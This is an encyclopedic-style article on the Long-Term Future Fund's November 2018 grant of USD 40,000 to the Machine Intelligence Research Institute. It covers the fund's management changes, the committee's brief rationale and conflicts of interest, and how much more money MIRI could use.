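# The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

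## The fund, its new committee and MIRI before the grant

On 30 November 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of private donations for work on the long-term future, gave USD 40,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The grant was the largest of five in the first round under a new five-person committee.

MIRI worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The committee explained its choice in three sentences of EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), a payout report (the public page where a fund lists a round's grants and its reasons for them). Three and a half months earlier, the same fund, under its previous manager, had paid MIRI more than twelve times as much, for rather different reasons.

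### EA Funds and the route of a donation

The LTFF was one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched on 28 February 2017, according to CEA's *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017). CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and time can do the most good. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) argued for the platform as a division of labour. A careful donor has to decide which cause matters most, which kinds of work help it, and which charities do that work well and still need money. With a fund, the donor could choose the cause and leave the other decisions to a specialist.

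*EA Funds beta launch* (Vaughan, 2017) explains how the funds worked. Donors chose how to divide a gift among global health, animal welfare, the effective altruism community and the "far future" (the LTFF's first name), and made a single payment to CEA. The money then belonged to CEA, which set it aside until the manager of the chosen fund recommended a grant. CEA's trustees had to approve the recommendation before CEA paid the grantee. The manager could therefore only advise, like the holder of a donor-advised fund, who gives money to an account at a charity and later suggests recipients. Vaughan acknowledged that this required trust in CEA, and that CEA had probably not planned for every awkward case, such as a manager resigning with money still in the fund.

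The LTFF is now closing. In August 2026, after more than 820 LTFF grants worth just under USD 35 million, EA Funds announced that a new Transformative AI Fund would take over much of the LTFF's field (Lundin, 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

All the first managers came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or from the Open Philanthropy Project, already one of the largest funders in these areas. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy and a trustee of CEA, ran both the far-future fund and the community fund. CEA chose these managers because they knew what Open Philanthropy planned to pay for and so could see which gaps it would leave.

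CEA also argued that the choice guaranteed a donation a minimum value. Suppose a manager finds nothing better than a charity that Open Philanthropy already supports, and gives it USD 10,000 from the fund. Open Philanthropy can then cut its own grant by USD 10,000 and spend the money on the next item on its list. The donor has in effect added to Open Philanthropy's budget, and each donated dollar does about as much good as the last dollar Open Philanthropy spends. Vaughan thought this a plausible lower bound. It depends on Open Philanthropy making the cut, and it would offer little reassurance to a donor who hoped the fund would find things Open Philanthropy had missed. A commenter called Larks had already objected that the arrangement seemed much the same as giving the money to GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, earmarked for the cause.

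### Nick Beckstead's tenure

In the new managers' question session of December 2018, a reader asked why the LTFF had made no grants between March 2017 and July 2018. Donors had noticed this inactivity by January 2018, when Stanley (2018) reported in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* that the fund had USD 348,167 unspent. A commenter calculated that this was 95 percent of all the money the fund had received. CEA told Stanley that managers had a great deal of discretion over timing and tended to make large, infrequent grants. In the meantime, CEA held the money as cash.

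Stanley worried partly about lost interest and partly that there was no date by which the money would go out. One commenter added that the longer a fund holds a gift, the further the manager's idea of a good grant may drift from what the donor had in mind.

A sharper complaint appeared on 23 July 2018 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its author charged that the LTFF and the community fund lacked transparency and accountability. By the author's count, the LTFF had made one grant, of about USD 14,000, and held more than USD 1 million. CEA staff had promised updates within weeks but had still not provided them months later. The author wanted CEA to appoint more managers and publish a plan, and urged people to stop giving to the two funds until something changed.

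By then, Beckstead had already recommended the grants that would empty both funds, though nobody had announced them. CEA paid the grants on 15 August 2018. The figures below come from *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018), a single write-up for both funds.

| Grantee | From the LTFF (USD) | From the community fund (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 488,994 | none |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning | 174,021 | none |
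| CEA | 162,537 | 56,061 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | 91,450 | 75,818 |
| Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to pledge money to charity | none | 393,939 |
| Total | 917,002 | 525,818 |

MIRI received a little over half of what the LTFF paid out. CEA, which ran the platform and had Beckstead as a trustee, received about a sixth for a project to expand academic research on global priorities.

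Beckstead suggested that the grantees use the money to save their employees' time or raise their productivity, through spending such as better electronics and childcare subsidies. He reasoned that the grantees' work was otherwise "much less funding constrained than it used to be", and that such spending would better reflect what staff time was worth and make staff more satisfied. He left the grantees free to raise salaries instead, or to use the money for something else if that seemed better. He did not consider university groups, because he believed university rules would get in the way of such spending.

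The size of MIRI's share is weak evidence of how badly MIRI needed the money. Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's staff numbers, with some skew towards MIRI because donors had put more money into the LTFF than into the community fund. He published no estimate of a gap in MIRI's budget, and for his opinion of each organisation he referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups. His remark about funding compared the present with the past for the five grantees as a group. It is evidence that an informed funder thought money had become a weaker constraint on MIRI by mid-2018, but he did not say that MIRI had enough.

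In his statement on leaving, which CEA (2018) published in its August update on the platform, Beckstead said he had taken the job on the understanding that he would make grants he could not make through Open Philanthropy, without much extra work. Such grants were rarer than he had expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget for these areas had grown so fast. He had mainly wanted to make his existing grants there larger but had been unable to, and this was a large part of why he chose the grants he did. To that extent, the LTFF's payment to MIRI was a top-up for an organisation that Open Philanthropy already supported, and Larks's objection of the year before had proved fair.

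Many donors were unimpressed. One community member complained anonymously that the only justification for more than USD 1 million was a paragraph and four bullet points. Others pointed out that anyone in the movement could have named these recipients without a fund manager's help. Beckstead's defenders could answer that an obvious recipient may still be a good one, and that skilled people in small nonprofits often go without things that would save them hours. But the fund's selling point had been research that donors could not do themselves, and the write-up contained hardly any.

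### A committee in place of a manager

Beckstead had told CEA in April that he was interested in stepping down, and the search for successors began in late May, so the July complaint did not prompt his departure. In its August update, CEA admitted that it had given EA Funds a low priority earlier in the year and regretted not saying so openly. It also explained that the balances it had published in March included gifts that donors had reported but CEA had not yet received, some of them from people who were only trying out the website. That may be why the LTFF paid out USD 917,002 when its critics believed it held more than a million, though CEA identified a different fund as the worst case.

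CEA also made more modest claims for the platform. It had assumed that managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would easily find grants that their employers would hesitate to make but that were as good as their institutional grants. This had not always happened, and CEA now worried that the decisions reflected too narrow a range of opinion. It conceded that a donor who knew the field well might do better alone.

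In October 2018 CEA (2018) announced the LTFF's new management team (the committee). Its chair was Matt Fallshaw, cofounder of the bag and wallet company Bellroy and founder of the software company Trike Apps, who was then dividing his time between MIRI in Berkeley and his home in Melbourne. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, joined by Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. The committee could fund any work on improving the long-term future, but CEA expected it to favour research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-run potential, and especially work on making advanced AI robust and beneficial, such as MIRI's.

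CEA preferred a team to a single manager for several reasons. A team could put more total effort into finding and vetting grants and write them up at greater length. Its members would together know more people in the community and have a wider range of views. CEA also wanted more people to gain experience of grantmaking.

CEA also saw a risk that a team might fail to agree or develop bad group habits. Each fund therefore worked out its own way of deciding. The LTFF's committee was considering approval voting, in which each member marks every proposal they would accept and the proposals with the most marks win. CEA treated the change as a pilot. It left the Global Development Fund under its single manager, Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, as "something of a control group", and planned to review the results after the June 2019 rounds.

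The LTFF would also now make grants on a fixed schedule, three times a year, in November, February and June. This reversed the position CEA had taken as recently as August, when it argued that managers should give when they saw a good opportunity and not by the calendar, since a good grant made later would probably beat a rushed one. The fixed schedule directly addressed the complaint about idle money, but it gave managers less freedom to wait.

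CEA promised that in the first round the new teams would make their recommendations in November and publish their reasoning, so that donors could see how each group thought before "giving season", the last weeks of the year, when many people decide on their donations. The November payout report was therefore meant to show donors the committee's judgement as well as distribute money. Each team would also answer questions on the EA Forum in December. A reader welcomed these plans but wanted some recognition that donors had foreseen the problems long before. CEA replied that feedback from donors and the community had largely inspired the changes.

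### MIRI in 2018

MIRI was trying to work out, mostly through mathematics and computer science, how to build very capable AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Its older research programme, Agent Foundations, was largely public. It was theoretical work on how an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, should reason and decide, particularly when the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

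The problem of "tiling agents" is one example of this work. An agent that can build a successor may want to do so only if the successor will keep the same goals. If both reason in the same formal system of logic, the agent would like to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this. It shows that a consistent system of the relevant kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot give blanket approval to a reasoner as strong as itself. One obvious fix is to give each successor a slightly weaker system, but then the agents' reasoning gets weaker with every generation. A design "tiles" if each agent can approve the next without that loss.

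In its summer update, published in September, MIRI (2018) reported substantial progress on the tiling problem and said it would probably give details later in the year. Six interns spent the summer on related questions. Some studied Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose specific actions one cannot predict. Others worked on subsystem alignment, or how to keep the parts of a single agent from pursuing different goals.

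MIRI was also trying to grow. Since 2017 it had been running what it called its biggest-ever hiring push. It wanted engineers as well as mathematicians, because that year it had begun a second, more engineering-heavy programme, its "new research directions". With CFAR, it held invitation-only workshops for possible recruits with strong engineering backgrounds. They also ran a summer programme for aspiring alignment researchers, which drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. But in September MIRI announced only two full-time research hires, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, both from software engineering.

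In the same update, MIRI thanked Beckstead for the LTFF grant, which it described as mainly for organisational efficiency and staff productivity. It said this money and a USD 1.02 million gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had helped keep it in the solid position it had reached after its 2017 fundraiser. In November, days before the committee's grant, MIRI described the new research directions in general terms and said it would keep most of its results private by default from then on.

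## Choosing the grantee and the amount in the November 2018 round

The committee ran a very short application process to finish the round before giving season, and it decided more quickly than it intended to in future, according to the EA Funds payout report. More than 50 smaller projects applied. The committee granted USD 95,500 of the about USD 120,000 available. Many of the other applications looked promising to the members, but they had not had time to study them well enough to approve them. They wrote that they might invite some of these applicants to reapply in a later round.

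| Grantee | Amount (USD) | Share of the round | The committee's explanation of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 40,000 | 42% | none |
| Summer school on AI safety (Jan Kulveit) | 21,000 | 22% | the full request |
| Online forecasting community (Ozzie Gooen) | 20,000 | 21% | basic setup and first tests |
| Ought, a nonprofit applying alignment ideas to real-world uses | 10,000 | 10% | small, because Ought was shorter of staff than of money |
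| AI Safety Unconference (Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco) | 4,500 | 5% | the full request |

MIRI's grant was a third of the money available. The committee classed MIRI and Ought as established organisations, which together received USD 50,000, and the other three grantees as new or smaller projects, which received USD 45,500.

The published record contains two minor discrepancies. The payout report's header gives the number of grantees as four, but the text lists five, and the total is correct only if all five are included. EA Funds dated the payout 30 November, but a copy of its report on the EA Forum, which lists all five committee members as authors, gives 29 November.

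The members were short of time. Answering questions on the EA Forum on 20 December, Habryka estimated that he had spent about 12 hours investigating grants for the round. He expected to put more time into the fund than his colleagues would. Even if all five members had spent 12 hours each, the total of 60 hours would have allowed only a little over an hour for each small project, with no time left for MIRI or Ought. Another member said the team had "keenly felt the time pressure" and would have liked longer on several applications, and attributed this to teething problems.

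More vetting would also have taken more of the managers' time. One reader in the same session supposed that each manager might work 150 hours a year and valued that time at USD 300 an hour, for a total of USD 225,000 a year across all the managers, perhaps a quarter of what the fund would give away. At that rate, 60 hours of work on the November round would have been worth USD 18,000, nearly a fifth of the money it distributed.

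### Three sentences about MIRI

The committee began its case for its largest grant by saying that MIRI was seeking funding to pursue the research directions in its recent update, *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), the 22 November post that also announced the privacy policy. This leaves unclear whether MIRI had to spend the money on those directions, or whether it had applied at all. "Seeking funding" could refer equally to a formal application or to the public fundraiser that MIRI launched on 26 November. The committee's count of 50 submissions does not resolve this, because it covers only smaller projects. Habryka later described a shared spreadsheet in which members considered applications alongside other organisations they might want to fund, so MIRI may not have needed to apply.

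The committee then said it believed the research was "one promising approach to AI alignment research". This modest judgement is the only one in the rationale about the research's merit. The committee did not rank MIRI's approach against others or say why it considered the approach promising.

The committee gave more of its reasoning about the summer school, which had asked for money to run a second year. It wrote that the first year appeared to have gone well, based on public materials and what some members knew privately about participants and their experiences. It explained that good events of this kind were valuable because they introduced potential researchers to interesting technical problems, and that "well-run" referred to the quality of the content, the participants and the logistics. Donors could not check the private information, but they could see the basis for the judgement and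 disagree with a particular step.

The committee gave similar reasons for the other two small grants. Gooen wanted to build a community of forecasters who would predict things such as how many people 80,000 Hours would persuade to change their career plans in 2020, so that organisations could use the forecasts to set priorities. The committee cited his work on Guesstimate, an earlier tool, and some members' conversations with him. The unconference was an informal meeting of AI researchers on the last day of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. For this grant, the committee relied on members' dealings with some of the organisers and on the quality of the alignment organisations taking part, and it made the money conditional on the event going ahead.

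The committee cited no track record, conversation or outside opinion for MIRI, and it did not mention the team. It almost certainly had such evidence to draw on, since MIRI had published research for years and some members knew the organisation well. Habryka said in December that he would avoid scoring applicants on a fixed rubric and would recommend a grant when his own understanding of the problem led him to expect the plan to work. The committee did not publish any such assessment of MIRI's new programme, by Habryka or anyone else.

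In the third sentence, the committee relied on MIRI's word about the use of the money. It reported that MIRI, in its fundraiser post, believed it could use more funding productively and gave examples of how extra money had helped that year. The committee did not say whether it agreed.

The committee's handling of Ought shows what an independent judgement might have looked like. It found Ought's approach "interesting and worth trying" and its team strong, but made only a small grant because it understood that hiring held Ought back more than money did. It also wanted to show future applicants the type of organisation it was likely to fund. Habryka said in December that USD 10,000 was the smallest grant the fund could make, although the unconference had just received less than half of that. One member said that month that AI Impacts, a group that studies the future course of AI, had been an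 exciting candidate in the round but had not seemed to have significant room for more funding. The committee did not publish a comparable assessment of how much more money MIRI could use.

The committee also did not explain why it chose USD 40,000. The other grants left about USD 64,500, so the sum was not simply the remainder. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Habryka explained that a second grant to MIRI was limited to USD 50,000 because MIRI's funding was already solid. The committee may have reasoned the same way in November, but that is a guess. It also did not say what results it expected from the grant, or how it had assessed, or would assess, research that MIRI meant to keep private.

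The dates make some of this brevity understandable. MIRI published its research update on 22 November and its fundraiser post on 26 November, and the payout followed on the 29th or 30th. The published rationale depends on both documents, so the committee probably finished writing it in the three or four days before the payout, though the members could have settled on MIRI well before that.

Readers also cannot tell from the November report which member wanted the grant most. From 2019 onwards, the member most excited about a grant usually wrote and signed its summary. For the unconference, though, Habryka later wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) that he had recommended it because the idea was good enough to create a lot of value even if Lummis ran the events only moderately well.

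### Small projects or established organisations

The committee wrote that it would have been interested in funding about USD 250,000 worth of the small projects that applied. That was twice the money it had, and more than five times what the small projects received. On the face of it, the USD 40,000 granted to MIRI could have gone to small projects instead.

But the committee had about USD 24,500 left over. It was limited more by time than by money that November, and a smaller grant to MIRI would most likely have left more money unspent until the next round, when small projects could have competed for it. An unexpected donation of about USD 715,000 arrived during that round, according to the Long-Term Future Fund, so the delay mattered less than the committee could have foreseen.

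One committee member said in December that the time a grant deserves depends on its size and on how much the committee already knows about the people and the field, and that the team would need less time if more of the money went to established groups. This may have favoured MIRI, a familiar grantee, in a round when the committee had little time, though the committee did not give this as a reason.

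In the longer run, the committee estimated that it could find about USD 800,000 a year of small projects worth funding. It assumed that the best balance was 40 percent for small projects and 60 percent for established organisations. This implied a total of USD 2 million a year, which the committee thought it could comfortably give away, with USD 1.2 million going to established organisations. The committee did not argue for the 40:60 split, and its first round was split 48:52. It also said that the estimate depended on what the major organisations turned out to need.

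In December, the members gave different answers when asked about the balance between small projects and established organisations. Habryka expected an even split. He thought small projects were short of funders and was more excited about the committee's grants to them than about its grants to established organisations, though he considered many of the latter excellent. Another member expected established organisations to receive 50 to 70 percent. This member thought a small project should get money only if it would do more good with it than the best existing organisations would, but that many small projects would pass that test because they need so little.

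A commenter on the Forum copy of the EA Funds report made a more pointed case for small projects. The commenter suggested plotting projects by size and by how well established they are, since plentiful money for large, proven organisations is little evidence of how much is available to small, untried ones. The commenter argued that large organisations are limited much more often by how fast they can grow and whom they can hire than by money, while small ones lack money, advice and people who can vouch for them. Counting only projects that seemed clearly worthwhile, the commenter estimated that new and small long-term projects were short of more than USD 1 million.

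If that picture was right, MIRI was among the well-funded organizations, and the committee would have needed a specific reason to treat it as an exception. A committee member basically agreed with the commenter. The member was comfortable with the fund giving around USD 1 million to small projects under its existing process, but beyond that amount would have preferred that other funders step in or that the fund change its structure.

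The committee's next round leaned much further towards small projects than any of these estimates. The committee made 21 grants worth USD 875,150 in total, mostly to individuals and small projects. CFAR, MIRI and Ought together received USD 250,000, or 29 percent of the total. MIRI's share fell from 42 percent to 6 percent, although its grant grew by USD 10,000.

### The demand for expert reviewers

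Some doubts about the committee's process predate the round. When CEA announced the committee in October, a reader called Dunja asked which members were experts in the research they would be funding. Fallshaw replied that he had followed the field for more than ten years and had advised MIRI and other organisations. He said he had chosen his colleagues for their intelligence, their knowledge and their connections to advisers and likely grantees. When the members did not know enough to assess a proposal, he said, they would consult Beckstead, Vollmer or outside experts.

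Dunja remained worried and drew a comparison with medicine. Besides liking a vaccine project's aim, a funder needs to know whether the methods can achieve it, what the researchers will do if they hit obstacles, and whether they have taken account of what others in the field already know. Dunja thought that only active researchers in the field could answer such questions, and that Beckstead's doctorate in philosophy and Vollmer's background in medicine, economics and charity evaluation were not enough. Dunja argued that the committee should work like journal editors, who screen submissions and then choose a specialist to review each one.

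Another commenter asked what expertise could mean here, since no university offers a doctorate in safeguarding the long-term future. Dunja answered that it depended on the proposal, so a project in a particular area of AI should go to researchers in that area, and a project in ethics to ethicists.

This seems right in general, but it would have been awkward to apply to MIRI. Few people elsewhere worked on the same problems, and the committee came to treat MIRI's staff as reviewers. In spring 2019 Zhu recommended grants to three independent researchers and noted each time that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work. To review MIRI, the committee would have had to find someone else, who would have needed written work to assess.

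The fund could still have asked outside researchers about MIRI's published work. Habryka did much the same a few months later for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who wanted to study how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka doubted that this line of research would lead to much, but he recommended USD 30,000 because several alignment researchers he trusted were excited about it. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or one as large, without their enthusiasm. That is less than the formal review Dunja wanted, but donors could at least see whose judgement the decision had depended on. Fallshaw had promised consultation only where the members felt they knew too little, and they may have felt that they knew MIRI well enough.

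### The members' ties to MIRI

In the same reply to Dunja, Fallshaw wrote that he had joined MIRI's board in 2014, had recently had to give up his seat, and was spending nearly half his time on MIRI projects. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* also mentioned his work at MIRI in its profile of him. A donor who read it could therefore have known about the connection before the grant, but the committee did not mention it in the payout report.

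Zhu very probably had a connection to MIRI as well. In its review of 2018, MIRI named "MIRI summer intern Alex Zhu" as one of two people who ran an AI safety retreat for students and alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2018) at the University of California, Berkeley, also listed an Alex Zhu among the MIRI participants in an August workshop for research interns. The committee's Alex Zhu mentioned in the Long-Term Future Fund report of August 2019 that he had been an undergraduate at MIT. The name, field and university all match, but none of these documents directly identifies the intern as the committee member. MIRI ran its summer internships from June to August, so if they were the same person, the internship had probably ended only a month or two before CEA announced the committee.

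No published conflict-of-interest rule for the fund from 2018 has been found. CEA's announcement did not include one, and the committee did not record whether anyone recused themselves from the decision on MIRI.

After the August 2019 round, Habryka described how the committee handled conflicts of interest. A member with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, would leave a note in the shared spreadsheet, and the others would decide whether that member should withdraw from the vote. Any member could veto any grant. If the conflicted member's vote had changed the outcome, the committee would describe the conflict in its public write-up. Habryka said the committee had historically worked this way, but he called the practice informal and was not certain that members had flagged every case. If the practice already existed in November 2018, the missing disclosure would suggest that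 the votes of Fallshaw and Zhu did not decide the MIRI grant, but the practice may equally have begun later.

The fund's written rules were still in draft in February 2020, when Habryka (2020) asked the community to comment on them in *Request for Feedback*. They were to supplement a general CEA policy, also unfinished, on members' "own" organisations. These included any organisation where a member worked or volunteered, had worked in the past 12 months, or held a board seat or similar advisory role. A member could not propose a grant to such an organisation, argue for it or help approve it, but could supply neutral information. Under that policy, Fallshaw would have had to stand aside from the MIRI grant, and so would Zhu if he had been the intern. Neither broke it, because the draft came more than a year after the grant.

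Habryka wanted committee members to recuse themselves from decisions as little as possible over ties outside CEA's general policy, such as close friendships. Usually only one or two members of a small, part-time committee knew a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to have ties to it. If they withdrew, their colleagues would either miss a good grant or take their word for it, voting out of trust rather than independent judgment. Habryka preferred to keep such members in the decision, seek more outside references and disclose the tie publicly.

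Several commenters on *Request for Feedback* thought this was too lax. One argued that a recused member could still share information, and that the other members would then have to investigate for themselves. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy advised a few donors who could ask for private details, while the LTFF's donors depended on what the fund made public.

The argument about lost knowledge has some merit in MIRI's case. Fallshaw spent nearly half his time on MIRI projects, so he was better placed than most outsiders to judge whether its unpublished work was making progress, and nothing in the public record suggests that he or Zhu acted improperly. But Habryka's alternative to recusal was disclosure, and in November 2018 donors had to connect Fallshaw's profile to the grant themselves. They had to do so again in spring 2019, when Habryka disclosed that he was technically an employee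 of CFAR in recommending a grant to it, but did not mention in his much longer write-up on MIRI that the committee's chair had worked there. Fallshaw left the committee that summer and Wage became chair, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

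## Judging whether MIRI needed the money

A funder who admires an organisation's work still has to ask what would happen without the grant. The organisation may already have enough money, other donors may be about to provide it, or something other than money may be limiting the work. Grantmakers use the term "room for more funding" for the amount an organisation could use well beyond what it already expects to receive. The committee published no estimate of this amount for MIRI, but MIRI had published most of the figures needed to make one.

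### The gap in the 2019 budget

In its fundraiser post, MIRI (2018) said it aimed to raise enough each year to cover the next year's spending. It thought this suited a fast-growing nonprofit with healthy reserves and a budget that went mostly on researchers' salaries. It therefore started by forecasting its 2019 spending at between USD 4.4 million and USD 5.5 million, with a best guess of USD 4.8 million. It had spent USD 2.1 million in 2017 and expected to spend about USD 3.5 million in 2018. The forecast left out the cost of moving to new offices, which MIRI expected to be very large and hard to predict.

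MIRI then subtracted the roughly USD 4.3 million it had raised between 1 January and 25 November. It set its main target at the amount still needed to reach the point estimate, and its target for "accelerated growth" at the amount needed to reach the top of the range.

| Forecast of 2019 spending (USD) | Gap after subtracting 4.3 million (USD) | MIRI's use of the figure | The committee's 40,000 as a share of the gap |
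|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million (low) | 100,000 | considered as a target, then dropped as misleading | 40% |
| 4.8 million (point estimate) | 500,000 | main target | 8% |
| 5.5 million (high) | 1.2 million | accelerated growth target | 3% |

The grant was 0.8 percent of MIRI's point estimate for its 2019 budget, or about three days of planned spending. MIRI spent just over USD 3.75 million in 2018, so the estimate it had made five weeks before the end of that year was too low by about six times the amount of the grant.

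MIRI was also in no danger of running out of cash. Its reserves covered about 1.5 years at the 2019 spending rate, which implies roughly USD 7.2 million. Leaving aside the office move, it could have operated into the spring of 2020 without raising more money. Missing the main target would have meant that its income was growing more slowly than its planned spending. A nonprofit that is hiring can reasonably worry about that, because each new salary commits it to years of expense, but this is a weaker need than that of a small project that cannot start without a grant.

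Other donors were also likely to fill the gap. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser had brought in USD 2.5 million, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. That was five times the main 2018 target of USD 500,000. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen a long way since then, so nobody could expect a repeat, but the 2018 target must have looked achievable.

MIRI comfortably passed its main target. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* records that the campaign raised USD 951,817 from 348 donors by 31 December. About 37 percent of the money came from matching schemes, in which a sponsor or employer adds to what a donor gives. MIRI did not state whether the total includes the committee's USD 40,000, which went out in the first week of the campaign. Either way, MIRI exceeded the main target by more than USD 400,000 and missed the higher one.

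MIRI reported raising just over USD 5.1 million in all of 2018, 12 percent less than in 2017, when donors had given large sums in cryptocurrency near the top of the market. The total included "$529k from 2 grants" recommended by the LTFF, which matches Beckstead's USD 488,994 for staff productivity plus the committee's USD 40,000. The LTFF supplied about a tenth of MIRI's income that year, nearly all of it before the new committee existed.

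### What extra money had bought

When MIRI launched its 2017 fundraiser, it forecast spending USD 2.8 million in 2018 and USD 3.5 million in 2019 if the campaign succeeded. Donors then gave much more than it had planned for, and it found more good uses for the money than it had expected, which was a better argument for funding it than the gap in its budget.

MIRI spent much of the extra money on recruiting. In February 2018 it ran an all-expenses-paid workshop on AI risk for programmers and computer scientists, thought it valuable, and ran seven more that year. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four took internships, and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also spent about USD 170,000 on nine research interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average. At that rate, the committee's grant would have paid for about two interns. MIRI could offer interns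 better wages than before, which helped it attract engineers who had other options.

MIRI also raised the pay of existing staff, some of whom had earlier asked for low salaries to keep its costs down. It spent about USD 300,000 more on a new office in Berkeley. The landlord of the most suitable space wanted a tenant from 1 November, two months before MIRI could move in, and the open layout needed rebuilding. MIRI paid for the empty months and the renovation, and believed that on its original budget it would almost certainly have had to take a much worse office.

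These are sensible things for a growing organisation to buy, though outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own account of the value of most of them. The recruiting results are the easiest to check. The smaller sum of USD 54,000 in grants for people retraining to work on alignment is poor evidence of what a general donation would do, because Open Philanthropy had given MIRI USD 150,000 specifically for that programme.

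MIRI wrote that it might be in a similar position again but was "not confident that this is the case", and that it could not promise to do as well with any money above its targets in 2019. The committee left out this caution when it reported that MIRI believed it could use more funding productively. However, MIRI's doubts were about money beyond the budget it could foresee. The fundraiser was only days old when the grant arrived, and the first USD 40,000 would have gone towards ordinary running costs.

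### Hiring or money

Nearly all the uncertainty in MIRI's forecast came from how many research staff it would hire. It aimed to hire ten researchers over 2018 and 2019. When the fundraiser opened it had hired two, and it called ten "doable (though ambitious)". Two days later it announced a third, Edward Kmett, a prominent developer in the programming language Haskell. It ended the year with those three. When it reviewed 2018, it thought six to eight hires by the end of 2019 was the most likely result, though nine or ten still seemed possible.

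MIRI's need for money therefore depended on how quickly it hired. If it hired slowly, its spending would be near the bottom of the range and the gap would almost disappear.

This fits the argument, made in a comment on the Forum copy of the EA Funds report, that hiring held large organisations back more than money did. The commenter called it an oversimplification to say, as many did, that the whole field lacked talent and had plenty of money from Open Philanthropy, and thought this view had done damage by hiding the shortage of money among small, unproven projects. According to another comment in the thread, a failed application also harms small groups relatively more, because their most capable people have to write it.

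The committee member who replied broadly agreed, but did not explain why MIRI should be an exception. The committee had applied the same reasoning to Ought, giving it only USD 10,000 because hiring limited it more than funding did. Public evidence suggests much the same was true of MIRI, which got four times as much.

Money can help with hiring, which is the best reply on MIRI's behalf. Workshops find candidates, internships let both sides try each other out, and competitive salaries bring in senior people, with Kmett as MIRI's own example. But in 2018 MIRI spent roughly USD 950,000 more than it had first planned, about a third of it on the office, and added three researchers. Unless many of the promising candidates later joined, spending more was a slow way to add researchers. Another USD 40,000 would hardly have changed the pace.

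### Habryka's case for a small grant

The committee gave MIRI a second grant, of USD 50,000, in its next round. Habryka explained that grant in the Long-Term Future Fund report of April 2019, where he discussed at length whether MIRI needed the money, a question the November report had passed over. This was one member's reasoning about a later grant, and the other members, or Habryka himself in November, may have seen things differently.

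He thought very highly of MIRI. He compared its ambition to the work of Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann, whose basic theories made sense of a wide range of phenomena. He thought a comparable theory of intelligent agents might well be necessary for a good outcome from advanced AI. He believed MIRI was making real progress, though he was unsure how fast. His example was an algorithm that learns reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. He had not expected such a result, and it made him less pessimistic about MIRI's methods, though he was uncertain how useful it would be.

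He also gave weight to the people involved with MIRI. Its core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status. He took this as a strong sign of integrity and a reason to trust their decisions even when he did not understand them. He credited MIRI with a large part in creating the community concerned with existential risk, through its writings and projects such as CFAR and the discussion site LessWrong. He also cited MIRI's funders and advisers whose judgement he respected, its engineers who had been early employees at good start-ups, and the most competent operations staff he had dealt with.

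Habryka ran LessWrong himself, so he knew that part of the record first-hand. The list of respected funders is weaker evidence, because those funders may have been relying on one another's judgement, and because having many funders is a reason to think MIRI could manage without the LTFF.

Habryka kept the grant small because MIRI's funding was "solid at its current level" and further dollars there seemed to do less good. He said he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away. On 1 April, eleven days after the payout date, MIRI (2019) announced two much larger grants: USD 2,112,500 over two years from Open Philanthropy and USD 600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on such risks. Habryka mentioned neither grant, so it is unclear whether he knew of them, but they support his view of MIRI's finances.

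In the same round, he recommended USD 150,000 for CFAR, three times MIRI's grant, despite serious doubts about it. Its founding staff had all left, and he feared its workshops were getting worse. But he gave more weight to its need for money. CFAR had skipped its autumn fundraiser while it looked into its own mistakes, and he thought there was a good chance it would have to dismiss a significant part of its staff without a grant.

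Yet he was uncomfortable giving MIRI so little. Funders in effective altruism had usually supported an organisation only when it could show a funding gap or when money was its main constraint. He thought this habit had helped many small organisations get started. But he suspected that the value of projects follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few are many times better than the typical one. He also expected much of a project's value to come from things that stay the same as it grows, such as its core staff and its choice of problem. If so, the best organisations should remain good places to give even after their most urgent needs are met.

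Suppose the first dollars given to one organisation do twenty times as much good as a dollar given to a typical one, and later dollars do a quarter as much good as the first. A further dollar would still do five times as much good there as at the typical organisation. A funder who looked only for unfilled funding gaps would give that dollar where it does less good.

Habryka saw three difficulties with this argument:

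- The funder has to know which organisations are the exceptional ones, and he had trouble working out how uncertain he should be about that.
- Where only years of work reveal how good an organisation is, it makes sense to support many of them and learn from the results.
- A lot of money in one place can do harm. The organisation may hire too many people or lose its focus, the money can attract people with bad motives and sharpen rivalries among staff, and the rest of the field may suffer.

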